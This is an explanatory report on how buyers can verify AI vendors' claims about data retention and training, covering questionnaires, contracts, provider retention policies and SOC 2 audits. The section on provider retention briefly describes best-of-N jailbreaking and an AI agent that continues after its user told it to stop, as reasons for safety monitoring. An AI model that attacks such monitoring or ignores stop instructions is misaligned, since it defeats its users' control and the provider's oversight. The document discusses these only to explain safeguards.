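In a hypothetical group of 100 vendors that promise to delete transcripts, 90 keep the promise and ten break it. When a buyer asks whether they keep it, all 90 that do answer "yes", and so do eight of the ten that don't. A "yes" therefore raises the buyer's confidence in a vendor from 90% to 90/98, or about 92%.

Multiplying odds gives the same result. Before the question, the odds that a vendor keeps its promise are 9 to 1. A "yes" multiplies them by the rate at which promise-keepers say "yes" (100%) divided by the rate at which promise-breakers do (80%), which is 1.25, so the new odds are 11.25 to 1. If every promise-breaker said "yes", the multiplier would be 1 and the answer would carry no information.

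Much therefore depends on why the eight said "yes". Some may be lying, and the prospect of a lawsuit might make a few of them reconsider. Others may mistakenly believe their answer, like the app vendor whose engineer moved the summaries to batch processing, so no threat will change it. Adding questions helps little if the same person answers them all from the same policy document.

Checking a vendor's answers can change them. ICAEW (2026), the accountants' institute for England and Wales, had a vendor's product specialist complete a detailed questionnaire about a piece of software. The institute's technical manager then went through the running software with the vendor's staff and confirmed most of the assessments. Where the two sides disagreed, the manager made the final decision and the response was changed. However, it is much easier to check visible features this way than to check whether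 data has been deleted from a server.

A buyer can get some of the same benefit by asking for a deletion record instead of a "yes". Suppose 90 of 100 vendors keep the promise. If 90% of those vendors can produce a convincing record, and 20% of the others can too by showing one system and omitting the rest, then 81 good vendors and two bad ones pass. Confidence in those that pass rises to about 98%. However, nine good vendors fail alongside eight bad ones, and the buyer has to go back to all 17.

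### Questions that someone can check

Purdue University's *AI Use Case Vendor Questionnaire* (2026) gives vendors examples of a weak answer and a strong one. In the weak answer, the tool "uses advanced AI to draft responses", which a human always reviews. The strong answer names the product and licence (Microsoft Copilot, Enterprise), the task (summarising transcripts of internal administrative meetings), the storage location (the organisation's own SharePoint) and the people with access (the human resources team). Purdue labels it "specific and verifiable", and most of it is, because an administrator could check SharePoint. The strong answer also states that no data leaves the institution's boundary during processing, a specific claim that an administrator could not confirm by looking in SharePoint.

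A form can also make it harder for vendors to leave things out. The ACLU (2025), a US civil liberties organisation, asks vendors to describe their training data or explain why the information is unavailable.

The law firm could rewrite three common questions like this:

| Weak question | Checkable version | What the vendor could show |
|---|---|---|
| Do you retain data? | Which systems store prompts, transcripts and summaries, including backups and subprocessors' systems? For how long, and what record shows deletion? | A retention period for each system, and the deletion record for a test meeting that the firm chooses |
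| Do you train on our data? | Which companies, including yours, may use our text or anything derived from it to train, fine-tune or improve a model? What forbids the others, and since what date? | The relevant clause in its agreement with the model provider, and the date of any opt-out |
| Is access to our data restricted? | Which job roles, at which companies, can open a transcript? Who approves it, and when did it last happen? | Access log entries for the firm's own account |

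The firm should choose the test meeting itself, because otherwise the vendor can pick one that it knows was deleted properly. Even then, the record covers only the system that produced it, so a copy in a forgotten debugging log would not appear in it.

### Why buyers should still ask

A written answer commits the vendor to a claim that regulators can cite, as the FTC did in its complaint against Zoom. The buyer can also compare the answer with the vendor's later statements and its contract.

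Answering a questionnaire can also show a vendor what it doesn't know about its own product. To say which features its zero-data-retention arrangement covers, the app vendor's engineer would have to check how the software calls the model, and might find the batch jobs there. In a 2021 post on the Educause Security Discussion mailing list, Nell Feldman wrote that a vendor's refusal to complete the HECVAT "raises a red flag for sure". In Feldman's experience, vendors that refused were new to the market or to higher education and had immature security programmes. This is one reviewer's impression, and it points to inexperience more than dishonesty.

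In many legal systems, a buyer who signed a contract because of a false statement of fact, such as a false questionnaire answer, can seek to cancel it or recover damages for misrepresentation. "We delete transcripts after 30 days" is a much better basis for such a claim than "we take privacy seriously". However, many contracts say that the buyer has not relied on anything outside the document, which can defeat the claim. Feldman generally asked for data-protection language in the contract even when the vendor had completed the HECVAT.

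### What companies publish without being asked

Privacy policies are free to read, but many leave out what a buyer needs to know. For a ranking published in August 2026, researchers at Cybernews, a cybersecurity news site, read the policies of 500 AI companies in 36 countries. Of these companies, 42% said nothing about training on user data and another 21% were vague (Chen, 2026, *63% of Free AI Tools Hide User Data Training, Cybernews Finds*). Compare the Cloud's *Two Thirds of AI Companies Won't Tell You Whether They Train* adds that 65% did not clearly disclose how long they keep user data.

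Chen's headline overstates the finding. Cybernews sampled AI companies, not free tools, and assessed how clearly they explained themselves. A company that says nothing about training may train on everything its users type or on none of it. Its business customers may also have separate terms, and Chen notes that providers typically do not train on business-tier customers' content by default. If the law firm's app vendor were among the 42%, the firm would know that the privacy policy made no promise about training, and would have to look for one elsewhere.

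Other reviews of AI companies' disclosures are less useful to this buyer. Incogni's *Gen AI and LLM Data Privacy Ranking 2026* (2026) scores 13 AI platforms, most of them best known as consumer chatbots, on 11 criteria, including whether users can opt out of training. Incogni sells a service that removes people's personal data from the internet, so it benefits when readers worry about privacy. Stanford University (2025) reported that AI companies averaged 40 out of 100 on a transparency index, well below the previous year's average, but the index also covers subjects far removed from customer prompts, such as environmental impact.

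Even with more detailed documents, people can draw too strong a conclusion. In 2025, Shrivastava and Gupta compared two AI assistants for businesses, Salesforce's Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot. They concluded that both achieve zero retention, Salesforce through its contracts and Microsoft through its cloud policies. But they gave no value for either product's retention risk, which they defined as the likelihood that data persists in logs, caches or storage after processing. Some of their details also fit that conclusion poorly. They said that Salesforce keeps audit and feedback data for 30 days, and in one passage they described Copilot's retention as only "near-zero".

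Shrivastava and Gupta also describe a safeguard that does not rely on the model company's promise. Salesforce replaces names and identifiers with placeholders before a prompt leaves its systems, then restores them in the reply. If the software catches every name, the model company never receives them. A meeting transcript would be a hard test, because the facts of a dispute can identify a client even without names.

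Shrivastava and Gupta report that the policies of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, allowed it to store user data in China and share it with third parties, including advertising partners. These findings are easier to believe because a company has little reason to invent terms that put customers off. Reassuring statements need more support, and some companies limit how far customers can rely on theirs. The polling company YouGov publishes *Our approach to Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for clients who are checking its use of AI. Under a heading about what clients can rely on, YouGov promises not to let anyone train AI models on their data. A few lines earlier, the guide includes the sentence "This document does not replace contractual terms."

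## Contracts, retention settings and custody of logs

A signed contract turns a published statement into a duty that the vendor owes to a specific customer. If the vendor breaks that duty, the customer can cancel or claim damages without proving that anyone lied. Once it sues, it can usually make the vendor hand over internal records, but it has to suspect a breach before it can do any of this.

### What a data processing agreement adds

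When the data concerns identifiable people, European law dictates much of the contract's wording. Article 28 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a written contract, usually called a data processing agreement, between the company that decides what the data is for and any company that processes it on that company's behalf. Many vendors offer the same agreement outside Europe, so the law firm may well get one even if the GDPR doesn't apply to it. The agreement allows the app vendor to process the firm's data only on the firm's documented instructions. The vendor must delete or return the data when the service ends, unless the law requires it to keep a copy. A vendor that trained its own model on the transcripts without instructions would breach the contract and would itself be responsible for that use under the GDPR.

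The vendor also needs the firm's permission to use subprocessors, and most agreements give general permission in advance. The vendor publishes a list of subprocessors and announces additions, and a customer who objects can often do little except cancel. These notices cover new companies, but not new terms at a company already on the list. In June 2026, Anthropic began keeping prompts to its strongest models for 30 days, a change that added no company to any vendor's list. An app vendor that moved its summaries to one of those models could have done so without telling customers and without breaching the usual notice clause. The law firm should therefore ask for notice of any change in how long a subprocessor keeps the firm's text.

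Retention periods belong in the agreement itself, because a vendor can edit a linked web page. Even then, somebody at the vendor can change the actual retention setting in a few seconds. Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* describes how an administrator moves a workspace (a subdivision of a customer's account) from zero data retention (ZDR) to 30-day retention. The administrator selects the option from a menu and accepts a dialog that adds a further section of Anthropic's terms to the customer's contract with Anthropic. From then on, Anthropic stores that workspace's new prompts and may access them for safety and security purposes. The law firm's own contract with the app vendor would stay the same.

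If a subprocessor fails in its duties, Article 28 makes the vendor fully liable to its customer, but commercial contracts usually cap the amount, often at a year's fees. If the firm pays $6,000 a year, the cap is one year's fees, and there is a 5% chance that anyone discovers the vendor training on transcripts, the expected damages are $300. If the cap and the loss were both $500,000, the expected damages would be $25,000. Lost customers and regulators' penalties would add to the vendor's losses, but expected damages of $300 hardly deter a vendor that wants the data. A small vendor may also be unable to pay $500,000, so it is worth asking about its insurance.

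### How far audit rights reach

Article 28 also requires the processor to allow audits, "including inspections", by the customer or an auditor the customer appoints. Large providers rarely let an ordinary customer inspect in person, because thousands of customers share their machines and one customer's inspector could see another's data. Under AWS's standard data processing addendum, customers exercise the right by instructing AWS to carry out the independent audits it already commissions. Under Microsoft's, customers are first offered existing reports and must negotiate anything further, including the cost. A customer with a specific reason, such as a breach, has a better case for insisting on an inspection, but in most years customers receive a SOC 2 report or a certificate.

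Banks have more leverage. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to financial firms since January 2025, covers their contracts for technology that supports a critical or important function. These contracts must give the firm, its appointed auditor and its regulators unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit, and no other clause may obstruct those rights. But the parties may agree on another form of assurance where an inspection would affect other customers. Detailed rules under the act let firms pool their audits and forbid them to rely indefinitely on certificates and reports alone. In November 2025, EU supervisors named 19 technology suppliers for direct oversight, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

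The law firm has no such regulator and no contract with the model provider. Its audit right covers only the app vendor, but a small vendor may agree to a useful audit because it wants the business. In an hour's video call, the vendor's engineer could share a screen and open whatever the firm chose, so the firm would see the settings themselves instead of a description in a questionnaire. The call should include the settings for the project that handles the firm's summaries, because OpenAI lets an account with ZDR turn it off for individual projects.

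On Anthropic's platform, the engineer can also run a live test by sending a request to a model that requires retention. If the workspace has retention off, the request returns an error unless Anthropic has authorised an exception. The error comes from Anthropic's system, not the vendor's, so it is better evidence than a screenshot. However, the test covers only one workspace at one moment, and the vendor could run the firm's summaries in another workspace.

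### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Until June 2026, regulated buyers could hope to resolve the question of provider-held logs by obtaining zero data retention (ZDR), but that month Anthropic withdrew it from its strongest models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists these as Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5 and their later versions. Fable is on general sale, while Mythos is restricted to approved partners. The change also applies when customers use these models through cloud hosts.

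Anthropic says it retains data from Covered Models because some misuse is visible only across many requests. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through. A filter that examines each prompt and then discards it can't detect the series. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that attackers also steal honest companies' credentials, which a provider has trouble noticing unless it can compare current traffic with earlier traffic.

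By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled route, for example after an automated flag, and each access is recorded in a log that reviewers cannot alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. An auditor could test these fairly specific commitments, but customers cannot observe the reviewers, and they can see the access log only if they qualify for an optional feature.

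Many regulated firms couldn't accept even this. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* lists financial institutions, healthcare providers and legal firms among those that had been unable to adopt the models. Customers told Anthropic that if another company stored their data, they had to notify all their own customers and update contracts. Many also work under rules about who may see privileged legal material or unpublished financial information, so only their own staff could review flags. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes Anthropic's August risk report, in which the company predicted that the decision would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention".

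### OpenAI's answer and Anthropic's revision

On 19 August OpenAI previewed a different remedy for the same problem. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that serious risks may appear only over several interactions, and gives the example of an AI agent that continues after its user has told it to stop. Axios reports another example that Aleah Houze, the company's head of product policy, gave reporters, in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access and what security tools can detect in a later one. OpenAI's system, Private Safety Processing (PSP), uses software to look for such patterns in stored text that OpenAI's staff cannot open. The text stays either in storage that the customer controls or in OpenAI's storage under the customer's encryption keys. If the software finds something,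 OpenAI learns the type of activity and can act against the account, while the customer investigates the content.

The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that Microsoft and Databricks were among the early testers, and that *The Wall Street Journal* described the preview as an attempt to win over unhappy Anthropic customers. The article also notes that nobody outside OpenAI could yet check the central claim.

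Anthropic moved in the same direction on 1 September. With its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), customers can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts under their own keys, and their own staff receive the flags. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers would get ZDR on the new models. Retention for 30 days remains the default for everyone else, despite some headlines that Anthropic had dropped the requirement. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* notes that the June policy still applies to non-enterprise subscribers.

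The remaining disagreement is about who should hold the evidence. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, told CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) in August that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, whereas OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the vendor to hold the alert. Gogia also observed that no system can detect behaviour over time without retaining some information. Anthropic's original position is strongest where the customer is the suspect or an intruder controls the customer's cloud account, because the suspect or intruder then holds the logs. The existence of EFS suggests that Anthropic does not think this risk outweighs the needs of established corporate customers. It kept its real-time filters running for them and reserved the right to withdraw the exception.

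### Where the two systems stand

OpenAI began a phased rollout of its system to API customers on 22 September, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by the AI consultancy Convective. By 23 November, OpenAI's documentation was referring customers to Appendix A of the white paper it had promised for September. The paper lets outsiders examine the design, but it is OpenAI's own description of its system.

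Anthropic's EFS was less far along. In late November the company still described it as due to roll out in phases from the autumn, and it had extended the temporary ZDR to Fable 5.2, released on 9 November. The temporary ZDR covers eligible customers' "own internal business applications". An app vendor that sells summaries to law firms is not running an internal application, so it would need separate terms, which Anthropic says certain products built on Claude may obtain. A law firm whose vendor claims ZDR on a Fable model should ask to see those terms.

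OpenAI also reserved the right to do what Anthropic did. If it withdraws ZDR from a customer for a particular model, the customer's text goes into the encrypted logs of its Private Retention arrangement. A harsher variant, Safety Retention, lets OpenAI keep text that its classifiers flag and have people read it. OpenAI may impose this variant if it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity".

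| Arrangement | Who holds the stored text | Who may read flagged text |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 30-day default | Anthropic, or the cloud host on some services | A small group of approved reviewers |
| Anthropic, EFS with all options on | The customer | The customer's staff |
| OpenAI, ZDR with PSP | The customer | The customer's staff |
| OpenAI, Private Retention with PSP | OpenAI, encrypted | Nobody at OpenAI, unless the law requires it |
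| OpenAI, Safety Retention | OpenAI, for flagged text | OpenAI's reviewers |

Some buyers did not wait for these systems. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*, which retells a September report by The Information, describes companies limiting which models their employees may use, and for which tasks, because they feared that their intellectual property would end up in training data. Retention does not imply training, and both providers rule out training on business data by default, but a company that can't check how its data is handled has some reason to treat stored text as exposed. Both providers also collect metadata about how corporate customers use their services, and some customers complained that they could not tell what it contained.

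Others were pleased. Anthropic's announcement includes a statement from the bank Wells Fargo, which helped design EFS, that its logs would stay in a "Wells-managed environment under Wells-managed keys". Anthropic chose which testimonials to publish, so they are poor evidence of how buyers in general reacted, but better evidence of what large banks had asked for.

### Following a record into the customer's storage

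If the app vendor sends the partner's transcript to OpenAI under ZDR with PSP, OpenAI's servers decrypt the prompt and run the model, as they would without PSP. A safety classifier then examines the exchange. According to Convective, if the classifier refers the exchange for further analysis, or a sampling rule picks it, OpenAI's software encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the vendor's own Amazon or Microsoft storage with a 30-day expiry. The vendor must not set its storage to delete the record earlier. OpenAI keeps an index and a note of where the record is.

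Later the software retrieves and decrypts related records and looks for patterns. OpenAI has promised to discard the text after this analysis and keep only narrowly defined signals of abuse. The vendor gets the full alert, and OpenAI gets a category and a severity.

Customer-held keys normally work in two layers. OpenAI generates a data key that encrypts the text, and the customer's own key service, run by a cloud host, holds a master key that encrypts the data key. To read a record, OpenAI's software must send a request to the customer's key service to unlock the data key. The key service can log the request, and the customer can refuse it by withdrawing permission. OpenAI warns that data encrypted this way stays permanently inaccessible without the keys, and that a customer who wants to stop using them must start a new workspace.

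The vendor can therefore check several things it had to take on trust when the provider held the logs. It can list the records in its storage, confirm that they are deleted after 30 days, and see in its access logs when OpenAI's software read each one. It can also compare those reads with the key requests. If the software suddenly read every record, the vendor would have evidence of it and could cut off access immediately.

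A customer with access to the storage account and the key log still cannot check what happened to the text before it was encrypted. Suppose the customer sends 10,000 requests in a day and 300 encrypted records appear. The storage account shows those 300 records but nothing about the other 9,700 requests, which OpenAI's servers also held in readable form while the model ran. If a second copy were written to a log elsewhere, it would leave no trace in the customer's account. The key log also doesn't show what the software did with the text after decrypting it. Encryption protects only the stored copy, so the customer has to trust OpenAI that there are no others.

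Closing that gap requires proof of which code the provider's machines are running. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on privacy-preserving infrastructure, proposes using remote attestation for safety monitoring. Remote attestation is a signed statement from hardware about the code it has loaded. Tetali lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the unsolved problems.

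In the law firm's case, "customer-held" means held by the app vendor, because the vendor is the provider's customer. The encrypted records of the partner's conversation sit in the vendor's cloud account, and the vendor's staff open any record the software flags. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* warns security teams that they will have to staff the alert queue themselves. A bank has people trained and cleared for that work, but at a ten-person app vendor it might fall to the on-call engineer, who would be reading a client's settlement discussion. The firm's contract should name who may open flagged records and require the vendor to tell the firm when someone does.

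Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options in EFS, and Anthropic leaves each one off unless the customer chooses it. A vendor could therefore truthfully say it uses EFS with only one of them turned on. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but the cloud host bills the customer for storage and traffic, which gives a small vendor a mild reason to turn on fewer options.

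### What survives zero data retention

OpenAI keeps images that its scan flags as possible child sexual abuse material, even under zero data retention (ZDR), because US law requires providers to report apparent cases. This doesn't affect transcripts, but if a meeting assistant also uploads screenshots of shared slides, those would be scanned, and OpenAI would keep any innocent image flagged by mistake.

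More of the exceptions come from ordinary features. OpenAI's documentation lists the retention rules for each endpoint (a separate address in the API for one kind of task), and the meeting assistant's two jobs fall under different rules. The transcription endpoint keeps neither audio nor text, even for customers without ZDR. If the vendor writes its summaries through the Responses endpoint, OpenAI by default stores each response for at least 30 days, in addition to the usual abuse-monitoring log. ZDR keeps the text out of both, but it does not cover stored conversations, files or batch jobs.

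Under ZDR, OpenAI may also keep an encrypted prompt cache on its processors' local storage for up to 24 hours, and it keeps the response to a background request on disk for about ten minutes. These copies are minor compared with a 30-day log, but "not stored" is not literally true while they exist.

Tools outside the provider's systems are subject to their owners' retention rules. A model can call remote services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to software. If the assistant uses one to file each summary in the firm's case-management system, the company that runs the service sets the retention period for whatever the model sends. The app vendor's own logs can also retain customer data. According to an answer on Microsoft's support forum, ZDR on Microsoft's cloud covers neither application logs nor prompt traces, the records engineers collect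 to debug a product. An engineer who turned on tracing to investigate a slow summary could be saving every transcript in full.

### The New York Times order

A court can override a provider's promise to delete data. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and the case later joined others brought by publishers and authors in federal court in Manhattan. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's outputs as evidence that the model reproduced their articles, and they worried that users who had used it to get around a paywall would be especially likely to delete their conversations. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, from then on and until the court decided otherwise.

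OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days, and it objected that the order forced it to break its commitments to users who had no part in the lawsuit. Sidney Stein, the district judge, upheld the order in June. It covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and API customers without ZDR, but not ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API traffic under ZDR. An app vendor that used OpenAI's API on standard terms that summer would have told the law firm that OpenAI deleted logs after 30 days. That was correct according to the vendor's contract, but OpenAI was keeping the logs indefinitely.

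OpenAI's obligation to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement between the parties that Wang approved on 9 October. The company still had to keep the logs it had already saved, along with logs from certain accounts that the publishers identified. In November, Wang separately ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

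Zero data retention protected customers here because a court cannot order a company to preserve data it never stored. Customer-held logs give weaker protection. CX Today quotes Anthropic's claim that EFS gives customers "complete privacy (the same as a zero data retention policy)", but EFS records exist for up to 30 days, and the opposing side in the client's lawsuit could ask a court to order the app vendor to keep them.

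## SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates

Large providers that won't let an ordinary customer inspect their systems usually offer a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report instead. An independent accounting firm examines how a service company protects the systems it runs for customers, and reports what it tested and found. This is stronger evidence than a questionnaire answer because an outsider has looked at the company's records. But the vendor picks the accounting firm, pays it and decides much of what the firm examines.

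### How an auditor produces the report

The vendor's managers first describe their system: what the service does, which software, people and data it involves, and what the company has promised its customers. They also list the controls meant to keep those promises. A typical control requires a second engineer to approve every change to the live software. The managers sign a statement that the description is fair and the controls are adequate.

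The auditor then judges the controls against the Trust Services Criteria, a list of outcomes published by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). One criterion requires a company to dispose of confidential information in line with its own confidentiality objectives. The criteria let the company choose its own controls. AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) says that applying the criteria "requires judgment" and adds points of focus to each one to guide that judgment. Effective controls should give "reasonable assurance", but not certainty, that the company meets its objectives.

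The criteria fall into five categories. Security is compulsory, and the vendor can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Tevora, a firm that performs these audits, says in *SOC 2 Updates* (2026) that the choice depends on the company's services, its commitments and its customers' needs. The law firm most needs confidentiality and privacy, but a vendor can leave out both and still advertise a SOC 2 report. Confidentiality covers any information the vendor has agreed to protect, such as a client's settlement position. Privacy covers personal information and includes criteria on how the company uses, keeps and discloses it.

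SOC 2 reports come in two types. In a Type 1 report, the auditor judges whether the controls were suitably designed on a single date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, usually between three and twelve months. Suppose the app vendor runs a nightly job that deletes old transcripts. For a Type 1 report, the auditor reads the job's settings on 30 June and considers whether the job would delete the right files. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also picks nights from the past year and checks that the job ran. A Type 1 report can be reasonable for a new company with no history to test, but the law firm should expect a Type 2 report from an established vendor.

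Even a Type 2 report covers less than many buyers assume. In *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*, Chio (2026) describes it as confirmation that specific controls within a chosen scope worked during a set period, and says it was never meant to guarantee security. Chio runs a company that sells vendor-risk software, so he benefits when buyers want more than a report, but his description is accurate.

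### Reading the app vendor's report

Suppose the law firm asks the app vendor for its Type 2 report in December 2026. The vendor sends 70 pages after the firm signs a confidentiality agreement, a normal condition because the report describes the vendor's defences. (Some companies also publish a SOC 3 report, a short version for the general public that leaves out the individual tests and results.)

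The auditor's opinion comes near the front. An "unqualified" opinion means the auditor found the description fair and the controls effective in all material respects. A "qualified" opinion makes an exception for a stated problem, and an "adverse" opinion means the problems are too widespread for an exception. Auditors can also disclaim an opinion when they cannot get enough evidence. The app vendor received an unqualified opinion. Many buyers stop reading here, but the opinion applies only to the system the managers described.

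In this case they described "the meetings application and its production database". AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2023) allows an evaluation to cover a whole entity, a subsidiary or a division, among other options, so a company can choose a scope much smaller than itself. The app vendor's engineers also copy transcripts to a test environment when they want to improve the summaries. The description leaves this environment out, so the auditor had no reason to examine it. The law firm can catch such omissions by tracing a transcript from the partner's laptop to the backups and checking whether the description mentions each system along the way.

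The vendor chose the security and availability criteria for its SOC 2 report. Availability covers whether the service stays up, so that a partner can get last month's summary, but not who keeps that summary. Because the vendor left out confidentiality, the auditor did not judge whether it disposes of confidential information as promised.

Subservice organisations are suppliers whose own controls the vendor relies on to meet the criteria. The vendor has "carved out" both its cloud host and its model provider, so the auditor did not test their controls. The report lists the controls that the vendor assumes they have. Under the alternative, the inclusive method, the auditor also examines the supplier's controls, but a large cloud company has little reason to take part in an audit of a ten-person customer. The law firm therefore needs the suppliers' reports as well. If it can't get them, it can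 ask who at the vendor read them and what that person noted about prompt retention.

The report may omit some suppliers. The vendor's managers decide which suppliers count as subservice organisations, subject to the auditor's agreement. If they class the transcription company as an ordinary supplier, a reader could read all 70 pages without learning that another company receives the audio.

The report also lists controls that the vendor leaves to its customers. One entry reads "customers are responsible for setting a retention period for transcripts". If nobody at the law firm has set one, the application may keep every transcript indefinitely, and the auditor's opinion would still be correct. The firm's IT manager can use this list to check the firm's settings.

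The test results take up most of the remaining pages. Three of the rows look like this:

| The vendor's control | What the auditor did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A second engineer approves each change to the live software | Inspected approvals for a sample of changes | No exceptions |
| The vendor removes a leaver's access within one working day | Inspected all three departures in the period | One exception: access removed after 19 days |
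| A manager reviews the model provider's security report every year | Inspected the record of one review | No exceptions |

An exception is a case where the control did not work as described. It does not automatically lead to a qualified opinion, because the auditor may decide that other controls made up for it. Here, a support engineer who could open transcripts kept that ability for 19 days after leaving. The managers respond that the engineer never logged in, but their response is in a closing section that the opinion doesn't cover. The law firm can ask for the login records. The third row has no exceptions, but it establishes only that somebody recorded a review. The manager may have filed the provider's report without noticing that its retention terms had changed.

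Finally, the firm should check which dates the report covers. The vendor's period ran from July 2025 to June 2026, and the law firm read the report five months after it ended. In September the vendor had moved its summaries to one of the Anthropic models that normally require 30-day retention, a change the report could not reflect. Vendors often cover such gaps with a "bridge letter", in which their managers state that the controls have not changed significantly since the period ended. No auditor tests the letter, so it is about as reliable as a questionnaire answer.

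In *The Delve Scandal*, Lazzarotti (2026), a lawyer at the US firm Jackson Lewis, suggests that buyers ask what infrastructure, vendors and risks are new since the auditor tested, who performed the audit, and whether that firm had a conflict of interest. The questions about the auditor were especially relevant to customers of Delve, a start-up accused of faking reports.

### What a clean sample is worth

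Auditors usually check only a sample of the times a control was used, so they can miss occasional failures. Suppose the app vendor's engineers skip the second approval in 5% of software changes, at random. An auditor who checks 25 changes has a 0.95^25, or about 28%, chance of finding no skipped approvals. With 60 changes, the chance is 0.95^60, or about 5%.

| True failure rate | Chance that 25 items show no failure | Chance that 60 items show no failure |
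|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78% | 55% |
| 5% | 28% | 5% |
| 10% | 7% | 0.2% |

A sample of 25 with no failures does little to rule out occasional failures. At the usual 95% confidence level, it excludes only failure rates above about 11%, while a sample of 60 with no failures excludes rates above about 5%. Even a 5% failure rate could matter for deletion. A vendor that should have deleted 2,000 transcripts in a year but missed 5% of them would still hold 100.

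The sample can still change a buyer's estimate considerably. Suppose the law firm thinks there is a 20% chance that the control fails 5% of the time, and an 80% chance that it always works. If the auditor tests 25 items and finds no failures, the firm's 20% estimate should fall to about 6%. After 60 items with no failures, it should fall to about 1%. A questionnaire answer rarely changes an estimate that much.

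The buyer may have to ask for the sample size, because auditors generally have to state how many items they tested only when they find an exception. For a test with no exceptions, the report may mention only "a sample of changes". Sample sizes should differ between clients with different risks. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) reports that the AICPA treats SOC 2 work as failing its professional standards when an accounting firm's reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical from client to client.

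The arithmetic also holds only if failures are scattered at random, and software failures often cluster. If the nightly deletion job broke for 14 days in a row and the auditor picked 25 nights at random from the year, they would have about a 36% chance of missing the whole outage. An auditor who spread the sample evenly, about one night in every 15, would probably catch it. Unapproved changes to automated controls can be even easier to miss, because auditors commonly inspect the configuration once and rely on the vendor's approval process to catch later changes. If an engineer altered the retention setting in October without approval and restored it in November, the auditor could miss the change if they inspected the setting in May and the October change was not in the sample of approvals.

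An auditor samples items from a record that the vendor supplies, such as an export of all software changes, and so cannot sample anything missing from it. The auditor should therefore check that the record is complete, perhaps by watching an engineer run the query. This check works well for a single database, but the auditor has almost no chance of finding a copy of the transcripts in a cloud account that the vendor's managers forgot or left out of the description, however many items the auditor inspects.

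### What a report can show about retention and training

The auditor tests the controls in the vendor's description, so a report contains evidence about retention or training only if the vendor wrote a relevant control into it. A sentence such as "we do not train on customer data" gives the auditor nothing to test, because it names no action that leaves a record. The vendor has to translate each claim into something that an engineer or a piece of software does:

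| Claim | Control the vendor could describe | What the auditor could test | What would stay open |
|---|---|---|---|
| We delete transcripts after 30 days | A nightly job deletes them, and an engineer gets an alert if it fails | The job's settings, its logs for sampled nights, and the response to each alert | Copies outside the described system |
| Our model provider stores no prompts | A second engineer approves any change of model, workspace or API feature, and a script checks the retention setting weekly | Sampled approvals and script results | What the provider does inside its own systems |
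| We do not train on transcripts | Training jobs can read only approved datasets, and a manager approves each dataset | Access permissions and sampled approvals | Training in an environment that the description omits |

The control in the middle row could have caught the app vendor's accidental move to batch processing if the second engineer knew that zero data retention doesn't cover batch jobs. Without such a control, an auditor could test everything else in the description and issue an unqualified opinion while Anthropic kept every summary.

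Including the confidentiality and privacy criteria helps only to a point, because both judge the company against its own objectives. A vendor that tells customers it keeps transcripts until they close their accounts can satisfy the disposal criterion by doing so. The privacy criteria limit the use of personal information to purposes the company has identified, and training a model on transcripts may fit a purpose such as "improving our services". The law firm should read the stated objectives before relying on the test results.

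The firm can also ask the vendor to add controls like those in the table to its next system description. A small vendor that wants law firms as customers has a good reason to agree, and the cost is modest if it already does the work. The firm could wait a year or more for the results, because the auditor can test a control only for the part of the audit period in which the control operated.

### The AI gap in the criteria

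No AICPA rule makes the vendor include these controls. The current criteria date from 2017 and don't require AI-specific evidence, such as a provider's retention setting for prompts or a record of which data went into a model. The AICPA last updated its guidance on the criteria in 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT appeared, and changed the points of focus but not the criteria. EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022) warned companies that they might need to change their controls and disclosures as a result. In August 2026, Tevora confirmed that this version still applied and told companies not to rebuild their programmes around supposed new requirements for 2026.

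The gap is narrower than it sounds, because the general criteria on access, software changes and supplier risk can apply to how an app vendor uses a model provider. *AI controls for SOC 2 reports*, from the audit firm Baker Tilly, recommends that companies fit AI risks into the existing framework in this way. But each vendor and its auditor have to work out for themselves how the criteria apply to AI. KPMG's *The future of SOC reporting*, a webcast for companies and their auditors, includes guidance on when a company's use of AI is relevant to an examination. Two vendors with the same product could reasonably reach different answers, and the law firm would then see AI controls in one report and none in the other.

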